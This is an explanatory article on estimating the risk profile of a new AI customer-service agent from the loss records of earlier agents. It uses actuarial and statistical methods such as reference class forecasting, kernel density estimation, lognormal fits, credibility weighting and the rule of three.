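# Estimating the risk profile of a new AI system from records of earlier systems

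## What a risk profile is and why earlier systems might predict it

The risk profile of an AI system is the probability of each level of harm it could cause over a stated period and amount of use. Insurers, reactor engineers and planners of large public works often start with the records of earlier cases when they estimate similar profiles. An analyst can try the same with AI by treating earlier systems as a sample and using their records to estimate how much harm a new one might do.

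In an invented example, a retailer wants to put a new AI agent on its customer-service line to answer questions, look up orders and issue refunds. Before release, the board asks how likely the agent is, in its first year, to cause more than $10,000 of harm, more than $1 million, and more than $100 million. The harm could come from wrong refunds, leaked customer data, bad advice that a customer acted on, or something nobody at the firm has thought of. The agent has no record of its own, but other firms have run similar agents for some years, and a few of those caused losses.

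### Frequency, severity and exposure

Most of the vocabulary comes from insurance. Exposure is the amount of use over which harm could occur, measured for this agent in conversations. Frequency is the number of harmful incidents per unit of exposure. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2001), a professional body of insurance mathematicians, writes it as F = kC/E, where C is the number of claims, E is the exposure and k is a scale factor that keeps the figures readable. If an earlier agent had 4 harmful incidents in 8 million conversations, and k is 1 million, its frequency is 0.5 per million conversations. A new agent with the same frequency and 2 million conversations a year would average one harmful incident a year.

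Severity here means the size of the harm from one incident. Actuaries often use the word for an average instead. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, divide $18,750,000 of reported losses by 7,500 claims to get a severity of $2,500. That average is useful for setting a premium, but it would be the same whether every claim cost about $2,500 or one cost $18 million and the rest about $100 each. A risk profile has to distinguish these cases, so it needs the size of each incident.

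The expected loss is exposure times frequency times average severity. With 2 million conversations a year, 0.5 incidents per million conversations and an average loss of $100,000 per incident, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. Engineers use the same kind of figure. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of a university textbook, multiplies the yearly probability of an event by its damage to get a risk in euros per year.

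Expected loss doesn't fully describe a system's risk, because very different systems can have the same expected loss. Suppose agent A causes $50,000 of harm in 60% of years, $2 million in 3.5%, and none in the rest. Agent B causes $50,000 in 20% of years, $2 million in 0.5%, $200 million in 0.04%, and none in the rest. Both have an expected loss of $100,000 a year.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
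| Expected loss per year | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of more than $10,000 | 63.5% | 20.54% |
| Chance of more than $1 million | 3.5% | 0.54% |
| Chance of more than $100 million | 0% | 0.04% |

Agent B is the better product in almost every year. But four fifths of its expected loss comes from one outcome with a 1 in 2,500 chance, and an analyst with one year of records from each of ten such agents would almost certainly find no example of it.

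Each percentage in the table is an exceedance probability, the chance that harm is larger than a given amount. The risk profile is the full set of these probabilities, one for every amount. Verisk, a firm that models catastrophes for insurers, distinguishes two versions, one for the total of all losses in a year and one for the year's largest single event. The retailer's board asked about the year as a whole, so it needs the version for totals.

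Actuaries calculate a yearly total from single incidents by adding up a random number of random amounts. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Aggregate Loss Guided Tutorials* present this as the collective risk model, in which the total is H = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N (S in the tutorials), where N is the number of incidents and each X is the severity of one. The model assumes that incidents are independent of one another and that their number is independent of their size. Software can violate these assumptions, as when a single fault overcharges ten thousand customers and produces ten thousand claims with one cause. An analyst can count the fault as one very large incident, but then the severity distribution must allow for incidents of that size.

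The argument against expressing risk as a single number is an old one in nuclear engineering. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Kaplan and Garrick list the possible scenarios in order of damage, add up their probabilities starting from the worst, and plot the totals as a "risk curve", which shows the chance of at least a given amount of damage. They regard this curve as the risk and reject the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance.

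They then say that one curve is not enough, since nobody knows the true frequencies. Their fuller definition is a family of curves, which lets a reader say, for example, with 90% confidence that damage above a given level occurs no more often than a given frequency. The retailer needs to know whether the analyst is sure of a 0.04% chance of losing more than $100 million to within a factor of two, or whether the records would fit 0.4% about as well.

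AI safety work has adopted similar definitions. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. They also find that established risk methods are still used comparatively little on frontier AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks.

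### The problem in one formula

The retailer's question can now take a general form:

P(H > x | z, e, D), where D = {(z₁, e₁, h₁), …, (zₙ, eₙ, hₙ)}

H is the total harm from the new system over the year, and x is any chosen amount, such as $1 million. z is the new system's features: what it can do, which model it runs on, and what limits the firm has put on refunds. e is its planned exposure. D contains the features, exposure and recorded harm of each of n earlier systems, the predecessors. The vertical bar means "given", so the expression is the chance that harm is larger than x, given what the analyst knows about the new system and the old ones. Inferring a whole distribution from a sample is called density estimation.

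The analyst has to make three assumptions to conclude that D is very informative about H, because the formula alone gives no reason to think so.

The records must be complete enough. A customer may find out about leaked data a year after the leak, and a firm may settle a complaint quietly. Insurers have a mild form of this problem. The Casualty Actuarial Society's textbook separates the date of an accident from the date the insurer hears of it, and Werner and Modlin give their $2,500 figure "as of 18 months" because it can still change. But insurers do routinely receive claims. Where nobody has to report incidents, the missing ones are unlikely to be a random selection, and the estimate of frequency will usually be too low. The records must also show exposure, such as the number of conversations, because twelve incidents in ten thousand conversations is a far higher rate than twelve in a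 billion.

The earlier systems must be comparable to the new one. An agent that only answers questions cannot pay out a wrong refund, so its clean record is weak evidence about an agent that can. Researchers disagree about how similar the systems must be, and in what respects.

The process that produces harm must also be stable. Even an exact copy of an earlier agent could have a worse year than the original if fraudsters have learned how to talk such agents into refunds, courts have begun to award damages for bad advice, or the vendor swaps the underlying model halfway through the year. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, describe how experts who estimate a quantity tend to assume normal conditions without saying so, and hold that "all bets are off" if conditions change. The experts' distributions therefore cover only part of the uncertainty. An analyst who carries old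 loss records forward unchanged makes the same unstated assumption.

### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the usual reason for starting from other firms' agents, even though doing so requires many assumptions and the engineers who built the new agent know it in detail. Their 1977 report separates singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. People lean on singular information even when it is thin and unreliable. When they plan, they judge the plan part by part and end up too optimistic.

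Part of the reason is that many small risks add up. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. If a project can fail in fifty independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one failure is about 39%. Few people sense this when they read a list of 1% risks.

Kahneman and Tversky called the two methods the internal and external approaches, and later the inside and outside views. A forecaster taking the inside view predicts from the details of the case, while one taking the outside view treats the case as one of many and looks at how the others turned out.

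*Beware the 'inside view'* gives the standard illustration, a story from Kahneman's own work. In the 1970s he led a team that was writing a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. The members wrote down how long they thought the rest would take, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had done from the same point. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the present team as slightly below average. The book took eight years. Before Kahneman asked, the expert had given an optimistic estimate like everyone else, although he knew the other teams' histories.

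It is a good story but weak evidence. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast a fluke. He argues more generally that a well-chosen class of past cases shows roughly where the answer lies, and can reveal that an inside forecast is not even close. Writers now use "inside view" and "outside view" in several related senses, and some would rather drop the terms, according to *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Here "outside view" means only an estimate from the recorded outcomes of a class of past cases.

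### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is the procedure that puts the outside view into practice. A reference class is the set of past cases the forecaster treats as comparable to the new one. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) divides the procedure into three steps and credits the theory behind it to Kahneman and Tversky. He also describes its first practical use, forecasting the costs of large transport projects.

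1. Choose the class. It has to be broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. The retailer might take all customer-service agents that can move money, or only those in retail, or only those on the same underlying model, and with each restriction the number of cases falls.
2. Obtain the distribution of outcomes in the class. For the retailer this means collecting the losses and the exposure of each predecessor and turning them into a curve, either by smoothing over the observed values or by fitting a standard formula to them.
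3. Place the new case in the distribution. An agent with a high refund limit belongs further towards the costly end than one that must ask a human before it pays.

Much of the work of estimating a risk profile is gathering data on earlier systems. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), obtaining good projects with valid data is the hardest and slowest part of the work, even for infrastructure projects, which have budgets and final accounts.

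Changing the quantity being measured sometimes makes comparison easier. Kahneman and Tversky point out that development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost but easier to compare by the percentage by which they ran over budget. Similarly, measuring harm per million conversations makes it possible to compare a small firm's AI agent with a large firm's.

Somebody has to judge how the new system differs from the old ones, and this judgment can bring optimism back into the estimate. Kahneman and Tversky correct for this by moving the forecast toward the average for similar cases. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The editor believes he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, which they convert into a rough correlation of 0.6 between his predictions and the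 outcomes. The corrected forecast keeps only that fraction of the distance from the average: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If an engineer is sure that the retailer's new safeguards cut losses by 90%, that estimate should also be moved toward the average for similar systems.

Moderate knowledge of a particular system also does little to narrow the range of outcomes, so its estimated risk profile depends mostly on the class distribution. Under standard assumptions, including normal distributions, the range for one case is √(1 − ρ²) times the range for its class, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. With a correlation of 0.4, the range is still 92% as wide as the class's. Kahneman and Tversky warn that nobody can reliably estimate the extreme ends of the class distribution where data are sparse, and this applies directly to AI. They also said in 1977 that their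 procedures had not yet been systematically evaluated.

### Building an estimate from the system's own parts

The main alternative is to analyze the system itself. An analyst lists the ways it could fail, estimates how likely and how damaging each would be, and combines the estimates. Reactor analysts do this with event trees, which follow an initial fault through the successes and failures of each safeguard, and with fault trees, which trace a failure back to the components that could cause it. In an event tree for the retailer's agent, one branch might start with a customer's forged receipt, which gets through a failed check and leads to a wrong refund, after which the same trick is repeated thousands of times.

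This method needs no predecessors. It can also take account of a safeguard that no earlier system had, and show which safeguard is worth improving. Its weakness is that any list of scenarios is finite and may leave some out. Kaplan and Garrick concede this point, which critics had raised about the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis of 1975. They add a category called "other", whose probability the analyst estimates from the fact that nothing in it has happened so far. That fact is useful evidence for plants that have run for many years, but much weaker evidence for a kind of AI agent that has existed for eighteen months.

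Past outcomes partly address this difficulty without any list. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, argues for reference classes on the grounds that the final cost of an old project includes the effects of risks that no planner had identified. The loss record of an old agent likewise includes failures that its builders never imagined, though it cannot include a failure that has never happened to any agent. Flyvbjerg admits that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. He still expects the outside view to do better for most projects, since most use well-known technology. New AI agents often do not, so his reassurance is hard to apply to them.

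In practice analysts mix the two. To estimate how often a turbine will trip at one power plant, Kaplan and Garrick start from general engineering knowledge and the records of similar plants. They then update the estimate with the plant's own history using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Werner and Modlin's textbook, published by the Casualty Actuarial Society, has a chapter on blending an insurer's own data with related data and also covers pricing a new product from other data sources. The retailer could likewise start with the class, adjust for the refund limit, and give the agent's own conversations more weight as they accumulate.

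Several kinds of evidence bear on whether records of earlier AI systems can help predict a new system's risk profile. Statistical theory describes the errors to expect when there are few predecessors and one rare loss can outweigh all the others. Researchers have long disagreed about what makes past cases comparable. Forecasters have tried related methods on construction projects, reactor accidents and cyber losses, where some of the outcomes are now known. Databases record AI incidents, and self-driving cars and some medical devices also have data on how much they are used. Developers have run the same tests on successive models. For systems with no usable record, analysts have simulated losses, borrowed a loss distribution from a different process, or asked experts to estimate one.

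## How past losses are turned into a distribution for a new system

The retailer's analyst has found ten earlier agents and knows only each one's total loss over a year. In thousands of dollars, these invented losses are 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 20, 35, 60, 150 and 900. To keep exposure simple, we assume that each agent handled two million conversations in its year, as many as the retailer expects.

The losses add up to $1,195,000, and the worst agent accounts for three quarters of that. The mean is $119,500 but the median is only $16,000. The simplest estimate sets the probability of a loss up to some amount equal to the share of past losses up to that amount. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open textbook by actuaries, calls this the empirical distribution. It gives a 20% chance of losing more than $100,000 and no chance of losing more than $900,000. A larger loss is possible, so the analyst needs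 a way to assign some probability to amounts between and beyond the recorded losses.

### Smoothing the losses

Kernel density estimation turns each past loss into a smooth bump and adds up the bumps. Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, gives a general formula, which for a single variable is:

f(y) = (1/nh) × Σ K((y − yᵢ)/h)

Here n is the number of past cases, and yᵢ is the value of case i. The kernel K is the shape of each bump, usually a normal curve, and the bandwidth h is the width of the bumps.

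Smoothing in dollars would work badly here. A standard rule gives a bandwidth of about $23,000, so almost half of the bump around the $2,000 loss would lie below zero. The estimated chance of losing more than $1 million would be about one in a million, although one agent in ten lost $900,000. Bolancé and Guillén explain in *Loss severity distributions* that insurance claims often cause this problem because many are small and close together, while a few are huge and far apart. The largest of the 1,000 losses in one of their data sets is about 120 times the mean.

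Their remedy is to transform the losses before smoothing them, so that the data are roughly symmetrical. One option is to take natural logs, which cuts the skewness of the ten losses (in thousands of dollars) from 2.5 to 0.66. Skewness measures lopsidedness and is zero for symmetrical data. A slightly stronger transformation would bring it closer to zero, but logs are easier to interpret. Buch-Kromann (2009), a thesis on insurers' large losses, reports that a more elaborate transformation gives a significant improvement for heavy-tailed data.

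The analyst still has to choose the bandwidth. Silverman's rule, a common rule of thumb, is:

h = 0.9 × min(s, IQR/1.34) × n^(−1/5)

The standard deviation of the logs, s, is 1.88. The interquartile range (IQR), the spread of the middle half of the data, is ln 60 − ln 5 = 2.48 if we take the third and eighth losses as the quartiles. Dividing the IQR by 1.34 gives 1.85, which is smaller than s, so the bandwidth is 0.9 × 1.85 × 0.631 = 1.05.

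O'Reilly's *12.3 Kernel density models*, an extract from the actuarial textbook *Loss Models*, describes a kernel estimate as two random draws. The first picks one of the past values, and the second picks a new value from a distribution centred on it. When the estimate is made on the logs of the losses, the second draw multiplies or divides the past loss by a random factor. With a bandwidth of 1.05, that factor is below 2.9 about two thirds of the time.

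Nearly all of the chance of a loss above $10 million comes from the $900,000 agent. The first draw has a 1 in 10 chance of picking that agent, and the second has a 1.1% chance of multiplying its loss by more than 11. The chance of a loss above $10 million is therefore about 0.11%, or 1 in 900.

Chen shows that a narrow bandwidth gives a jagged curve that follows random variation in the sample, while a wide one blurs real features. The best bandwidth shrinks only with the fifth root of the number of cases, so halving it takes 32 times as many cases. *Loss Data Analytics* smooths the logs of a property fund's claims with an automatic bandwidth of 0.33 and finds that a bandwidth of 1 can hide local detail. An analyst with only ten agents has to accept that much blurring.

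The bandwidth affects the tail of the distribution far more than the middle. A bandwidth of 0.5 lowers the chance of losing more than $10 million to 1 in 14 million. Another common rule of thumb gives a bandwidth of 1.26, which raises the chance to 1 in 350. Even the definition of a quartile affects the estimate. The statistics program R interpolates between data points by default, which gives a bandwidth of 0.95 and lowers the chance to about 1 in 1,800.

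The choice of kernel matters for questions about extreme losses. Chen also says that it matters little, which is true of the average error over the whole curve. The Epanechnikov kernel, a popular alternative to the normal curve, has a bump that is zero beyond a fixed distance from its center. If its bumps have the same standard deviation as before, the estimate assigns zero probability to losses above $9.5 million.

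Some methods widen the bumps where data are sparse. *Estimating a Signal In the Presence of an Unknown Background* (2011) describes one that first makes a rough estimate and then uses a larger bandwidth wherever that estimate is low. This suits loss data, but the analyst has to choose how much to widen the bumps. Doubling the width of only the $900,000 agent's bump would raise the chance of a loss above $10 million from 0.11% to 1.3%.

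### Fitting a lognormal curve

The analyst could instead assume a shape for the whole distribution and use the data only to set its parameters. A common choice for losses is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a normal curve. The natural logs of the ten losses, measured in thousands of dollars, have a mean of 3.042 and a standard deviation of 1.885. The 99th percentile of a normal curve lies 2.326 standard deviations above its mean, so the 99th percentile of the loss is exp(3.042 + 2.326 × 1.885) thousand dollars, or about $1.7 million.

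A loss of $10 million has a log of 9.210, which is 3.27 standard deviations above the mean. The chance of a larger loss is 0.053%, half the kernel estimate.

| Chance of a yearly loss above | Ten past agents | Kernel estimate | Lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| $1 million | 0% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| $10 million | 0% | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| $100 million | 0% | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 290,000 |

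The two methods agree except at loss sizes for which there are no data. The kernel estimate is higher at $1 million because it puts a tenth of its probability around the $900,000 agent, whereas such an agent is unlikely under the lognormal curve. At $100 million the lognormal estimate is higher, because each bump in the kernel estimate is narrower than the lognormal curve and falls away faster. The retailer's board asked about $100 million, so the answer it gets depends almost entirely on the mathematical shape the analyst picked. A power law fitted to the same losses would make such an outcome far more likely than either method does.

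Small choices in how the curve is fitted also affect the estimate. *Loss Data Analytics* fits its curves by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. For the lognormal, this means dividing the sum of squared deviations by ten instead of nine, which lowers the standard deviation to 1.79 and roughly halves the chance of a loss above $10 million, to 0.028%.

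An exercise in the textbook also shows how imprecisely a few losses determine the curve. It fits a lognormal distribution to six losses and estimates a mean loss of about 153,000, with a 95% confidence interval from −370,000 to 677,000. The textbook replaces the lower end with zero because a loss can't be negative.

A fitted curve is easy to explain and to extend, for instance by letting its mean depend on an agent's features. *Loss Data Analytics* recommends checking the curve against the smoothed or raw data, neither of which depends on an assumed shape. For the ten agents, this check would support the curve up to about $150,000, but above that there is only one loss to compare it with.

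### Separating the number of incidents from their size

A yearly total of $60,000 could come from one bad leak or thirty wrong refunds. Suppose the ten firms also counted incidents and had 80 between them in 20 million conversations. The rate is then 4 per million, and the average severity is just under $15,000. With these counts, the analyst can use the collective risk model from the previous section, fitting one distribution to the number of incidents and another to the severity of each.

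The usual starting point for modeling the number of incidents is the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant rate. With two million conversations a year, the retailer's agent would average eight incidents. For severity, suppose a lognormal distribution with a median of $2,000 and a log standard deviation of 2 fits the losses from the 80 incidents. Its mean is $14,800, so the expected yearly loss is about $118,000, close to the average for the ten agents.

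Few pairs of distributions give a simple formula for the yearly total, so analysts simulate it. *Loss Data Analytics* sets out the steps:

1. Draw a number of incidents from the count distribution.
2. Draw a severity for each of those incidents.
3. Add up the severities to get one simulated year.
4. Repeat many times, and read off the share of years in which the total is above each amount.

One simulated year might have seven incidents that cost $300, $700, $1,500, $2,000, $6,000, $14,000 and $130,000, for a total of $154,500. In most years, one or two incidents would make up most of the loss.

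This approach lets the analyst change one part at a time. If the retailer expects twice as many conversations, the average number of incidents doubles and the severity distribution stays the same. If a human must approve every refund above $500, wrong refunds become smaller but not necessarily rarer. The approach also uses the data better, since 80 incidents provide more information about severity than ten yearly totals do.

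The difficulty with the tail remains, however. In this model, the chance that at least one incident costs more than $10 million is about 0.008% a year. If severity instead has a median of $650 and a log standard deviation of 2.5, the average severity and expected yearly loss stay the same, but the chance of an incident above $10 million rises to 0.046%, nearly six times as high. An analyst would need good data on large incidents to tell these two severity curves apart.

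Simulation adds sampling error. With the first severity curve, only about eight of 100,000 simulated years would include an incident above $10 million, too few for a stable estimate. Simulating more years solves this, but it won't correct a wrong severity curve.

In AI, this method has so far been used for pricing. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) applies it to AI subscriptions, where customers pay a fixed fee and a few heavy users cost the provider far more than they pay. Each prompt or session counts as an "incident", and its severity is the cost of the computing, so the model estimates expense rather than harm. Gomes argues that the Poisson distribution rarely fits usage data because counts vary more between users than it allows, and suggests the negative binomial, which lets the underlying rate differ from user to user. Counts of harmful incidents probably have the same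 problem, since some agents cause harm more often than others.

### Giving similar systems more weight

So far all ten agents have counted equally, whatever they could do. The formula in the previous section asked for something narrower, the distribution of harm given the new system's features. Statisticians call this conditional density estimation. A simple version keeps the kernel estimate but gives each past case a weight wᵢ:

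f(y | z) = (1/h) × Σ wᵢ × K((y − yᵢ)/h)

The weights add up to 1 and are larger for predecessors whose features are closer to z, the features of the new system. How to judge closeness is a separate question, so the scores here are assumed. The agents that lost $35,000, $150,000 and $900,000 each score 1 because they could issue refunds, as the retailer's agent can. Those that lost $8,000, $20,000 and $60,000 each score 0.3 because they could look up orders but not pay out money. The other four only answered questions, so each scores 0.1. The scores add up to 4.3, and dividing each by 4.3 gives the weights.

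The $900,000 agent now has a weight of 23% instead of 10%. With the same bandwidth, the chance of a loss above $10 million rises from 0.11% to 0.26%.

The price is a smaller sample. Analysts usually measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about as steady an average:

n_eff = (Σ scores)² / Σ scores² = 4.3² / 3.31 = 5.6

The analyst still has ten agents, but they provide only about as much information as five or six would. A smaller sample needs a wider bandwidth. If 5.6 replaces 10 in Silverman's rule and the spread stays the same, the bandwidth becomes 1.18. The chance of a loss above $10 million rises again, to 0.49%, which is more than four times the original figure even though the ten losses are the same.

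The result depends heavily on which agent had the $900,000 loss. If it had come from an agent that only answered questions, and the $12,000 loss from one that paid refunds, the effective sample size would still be 5.6, but the chance of losing more than $10 million would fall from 0.26% to 0.027%. The judgment of whether one old system resembles the new one can therefore change the tail more than the choice between a kernel and a lognormal curve.

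Matching on more features leaves fewer matches. If half of all agents share any given feature with the new one, and the features are unrelated, only one or two of the ten will match it on three features. Insurers avoid this problem by using a model that estimates the effect of each feature separately. *Loss Data Analytics* fits such a model to 7,483 car insurance policies from Singapore. It starts from a base rate of 0.167 claims a year and multiplies it by a factor for each feature. For a 40-year-old man with a seven-year-old car, the expected rate is 0.167 × 1.173 × 0.553 × 0.758 = 0.082 claims a year.

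Every policy helps to estimate every factor, so the insurer doesn't need records of drivers who closely match this one. But the model assumes that the features don't interact much, so that an old car, for example, lowers the rate by the same proportion for every driver. That assumption looks risky for AI agents, because the power to issue refunds and a tendency to accept forged receipts may each be harmless alone but expensive together. Ten agents are also too few to estimate more than one or two factors.

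### Blending in the new agent's own record

Suppose the retailer runs a pilot in which the agent has 5 harmful incidents in half a million conversations. That is a rate of 10 per million, compared with a class average of 4. The analyst could use the pilot's rate, or attribute the difference to chance and use the class average. Partial pooling gives an estimate between the two, with more weight on the agent's own record as the number of conversations grows.

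Actuaries call this credibility. In the version named after the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann, the estimate is:

estimate = Z × (own rate) + (1 − Z) × (class rate), where Z = m/(m + K)

Here m is the agent's own exposure, and K is the exposure at which the agent's record and the class's record get equal weight. If K is one million conversations, Z is 0.5/1.5, or one third, and the estimate is ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 4 = 6 incidents per million conversations.

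A Bayesian calculation gives the same answer. Before the pilot, the analyst describes the agent's unknown incident rate with a gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers. Suppose this prior has a mean of 4 incidents per million conversations and carries as much weight as data from one million conversations. The pilot adds 5 incidents in half a million conversations, so the new mean is (4 + 5)/(1 + 0.5) = 6 incidents per million. *Loss Data Analytics* proves that the two methods agree whenever counts follow a Poisson distribution and the prior is a gamma.

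The Bayesian version also gives a range. Before the pilot, there was a 95% chance that the true rate was between 1.1 and 8.8 incidents per million conversations. After the pilot's half a million conversations, the range was 2.7 to 10.5, which is higher but no narrower. If the agent kept having 10 incidents per million, the estimate would reach 8 after two million conversations and 9.4 after nine million.

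It may seem odd that a class with 20 million conversations behind it counts for only one million. Those conversations establish the class average fairly well, but they can't show where in the class the new agent belongs. Bühlmann's K reflects this:

K = (average variance within a system) / (variance between systems' true rates)

For Poisson counts, the variance within a system equals the average rate, which is 4. The gamma prior implies that true rates vary between systems with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2), so K is 4/4 = 1, or one million conversations. If the systems were more alike, with a standard deviation of 1, K would be four million and the same pilot would move the estimate only to 4.7. The analyst has to estimate the variation between systems from ten agents, and *Loss Data Analytics* notes that actuaries sometimes choose K by judgment.

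An older rule, limited fluctuation credibility, would have given the pilot much less weight. It sets the number of claims an insurer needs before it can rely on a group's own record alone. *Loss Data Analytics* calculates that 1,537 claims are needed for the number of claims to fall within 5% of its expected value 95% of the time. For total losses with a power-law severity of tail index 3, the figure is 6,147. With fewer claims, the weight given to the group's record is the square root of its claim count divided by the required number. Five incidents would get a weight of √(5/1,537), about 6%, and the estimate would hardly move from 4.

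The older rule limits only the noise in the agent's own record. Bühlmann's rule also accounts for how poorly the class's record may predict the agent's losses, so it is the better choice when predecessors differ as much as AI agents do.

The same gamma distribution adds the variation that the Poisson count lacked. *About the Justification of Experience Rating* (2010) shows that when a Poisson rate follows a gamma distribution, the next count follows a negative binomial. Before the pilot, both the Poisson and the negative binomial give 8 expected incidents in two million conversations. But the negative binomial raises the standard deviation from 2.8 to 4.9, and the chance of a year without any incident from 0.03% to 1.2%. Insurers still build on this idea. *The Negative Binomial Chain-Ladder* (2026) uses gamma-distributed variation to model the number of claims for which an insurer must set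 money aside.

When no AI system provides a useful reference class, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes taking the starting distribution from a different process.

The pilot provides much less information about large losses than about frequency. Raising the rate from 4 to 6 raises the expected number of incidents from 8 to 12 a year. In the first severity model, this raises the yearly chance of a loss above $10 million from 0.008% to 0.012%. The pilot's five incidents, probably all small, barely change the severity distribution, so the increase comes entirely from the higher number of incidents.

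### Scoring the forecast

An analyst can't choose between candidate distributions by checking each against the data that produced it. Bolancé and Guillén point out that a kernel estimate has a bump at every past loss, so it will look good at exactly those points. Making the bumps narrower would make the fit at those points look even better.

The analyst can hold out one predecessor, fit the model to the other nine, and see how much probability the fitted curve puts near the loss left out, then repeat this for all ten. A common measure is the log score, which is the logarithm of the predicted density at the actual outcome. Higher scores are better. Forecasters value it because they maximize their expected score only by reporting the distribution they believe. It also penalizes overconfidence severely, since a forecast scores minus infinity if it gave zero density to the actual outcome.

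Both models can be scored on the logs of the ten losses, with the kernel bandwidth kept at 1.05:

| | Other nine agents | $900,000 agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal fit | −17.3 | −5.6 | −22.9 |
| Kernel estimate | −18.3 | −4.4 | −22.7 |

The lognormal scores better on the nine ordinary agents, and the kernel estimate scores better overall only because of the one disaster. That lead also depends on computing the bandwidth from all ten agents, when strictly it should come from only the nine that remain after one is left out. With the $900,000 agent left out, Silverman's rule gives 0.83, and the kernel's score for that agent drops to −5.2, which alone is enough to put the lognormal ahead.

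Forecasters also check calibration. Across many forecasts, events given a 10% chance should happen about 10% of the time, and 80% of outcomes should fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles. The lognormal passes this second test because eight of the ten held-out losses fall inside that range, but passing does not rule out serious errors in the tail. When the analyst fits the lognormal to the nine smaller losses, it gives only a 0.17% chance of a loss as large as $900,000.

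A harder and more realistic test would be to forecast each agent only from those released before it. With ten agents, there would be very few such forecasts, and the first ones would be based on two or three losses.

None of these tests can show which model is right about losses above $10 million. The kernel estimate implies an average of one such loss in about 900 yearly records, and the lognormal model implies one in about 1,900. Both models give at least a 98.9% chance that ten records will contain none.

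## What few predecessors and heavy tails do to the estimate

Some conclusions about the retailer's agent hold regardless of the shape of the loss distribution. Comparing a more precise answer with them shows how much of that answer comes from the analyst's assumptions.

### Limits that hold for any distribution

Suppose the losses of the ten past agents and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Each of the eleven agents is then equally likely to have the largest loss, so the new agent has a 1 in 11 chance, about 9%, of exceeding every past loss, or slightly less if ties are possible. By the same reasoning, it has a 2 in 11 chance of exceeding the second-largest past loss, $150,000.

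With n predecessors, the chance that the new system's loss exceeds every past loss is 1/(n + 1). An analyst who wants to use the largest past loss as an upper bound therefore needs 19 predecessors for 95% confidence and 99 for 99% confidence. With fewer, no finite bound reaches that confidence for every distribution. Agent B in the first section had a 1 in 2,500 chance of a disaster, and a bound with only that chance of being exceeded would require 2,499 predecessors.

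The result doesn't require independence. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two cases, each either 0 or 1. Both are 0 with probability 1/8, both are 1 with probability 1/8, and each of the two mixed results has probability 3/8. Knowing one value helps predict the other, but the cases are still exchangeable because swapping them doesn't change the probabilities.

Exchangeability fails if losses have a trend. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the most severe AI incidents appear to be getting worse, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. If so, the newest agent has a greater than 1 in 11 chance of setting a record loss.

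The 1 in 11 chance is also an average over all the sets of ten records that might have occurred. In this set the worst loss, $900,000, is six times the second worst, so a new system is less likely than usual to exceed it if the lognormal model is right. Under the fitted lognormal curve, that chance is only 2.3%, or 4.5% after allowing for uncertainty in the curve's two parameters. Exchangeability alone gives no information about how far above $900,000 a new worst loss would be.

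### The rule of three

None of the ten agents lost more than $1 million. Suppose each had the same independent chance p of doing so in a year. The chance of no such loss in n yearly records is (1 − p)ⁿ, and a 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this 5%. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, solves the equation by taking logs:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

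For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley. It recommends the rule to anyone who might take a run of trouble-free operations as proof of safety.

For ten agents the rule gives an upper bound of 30%, and the exact bound is 26%. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, the approximation is meant for samples above 30. Ten records with no loss above $1 million are therefore compatible with a process in which one agent in four has such a loss in any given year. Lowering the bound to 0.04% would take about 7,500 yearly records without such a loss.

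Counting conversations instead of agents makes the sample look much larger, but it doesn't help because the exposure is the same. Observing no such loss in 20 million conversations gives an upper bound of 0.15 per million. At that rate, the two million conversations planned for the new agent would produce an average of 0.3 such losses, with a 26% chance of at least one.

The bound also assumes that the records include every loss above $1 million. If they capture only half of those losses, the bound roughly doubles to 6/n.

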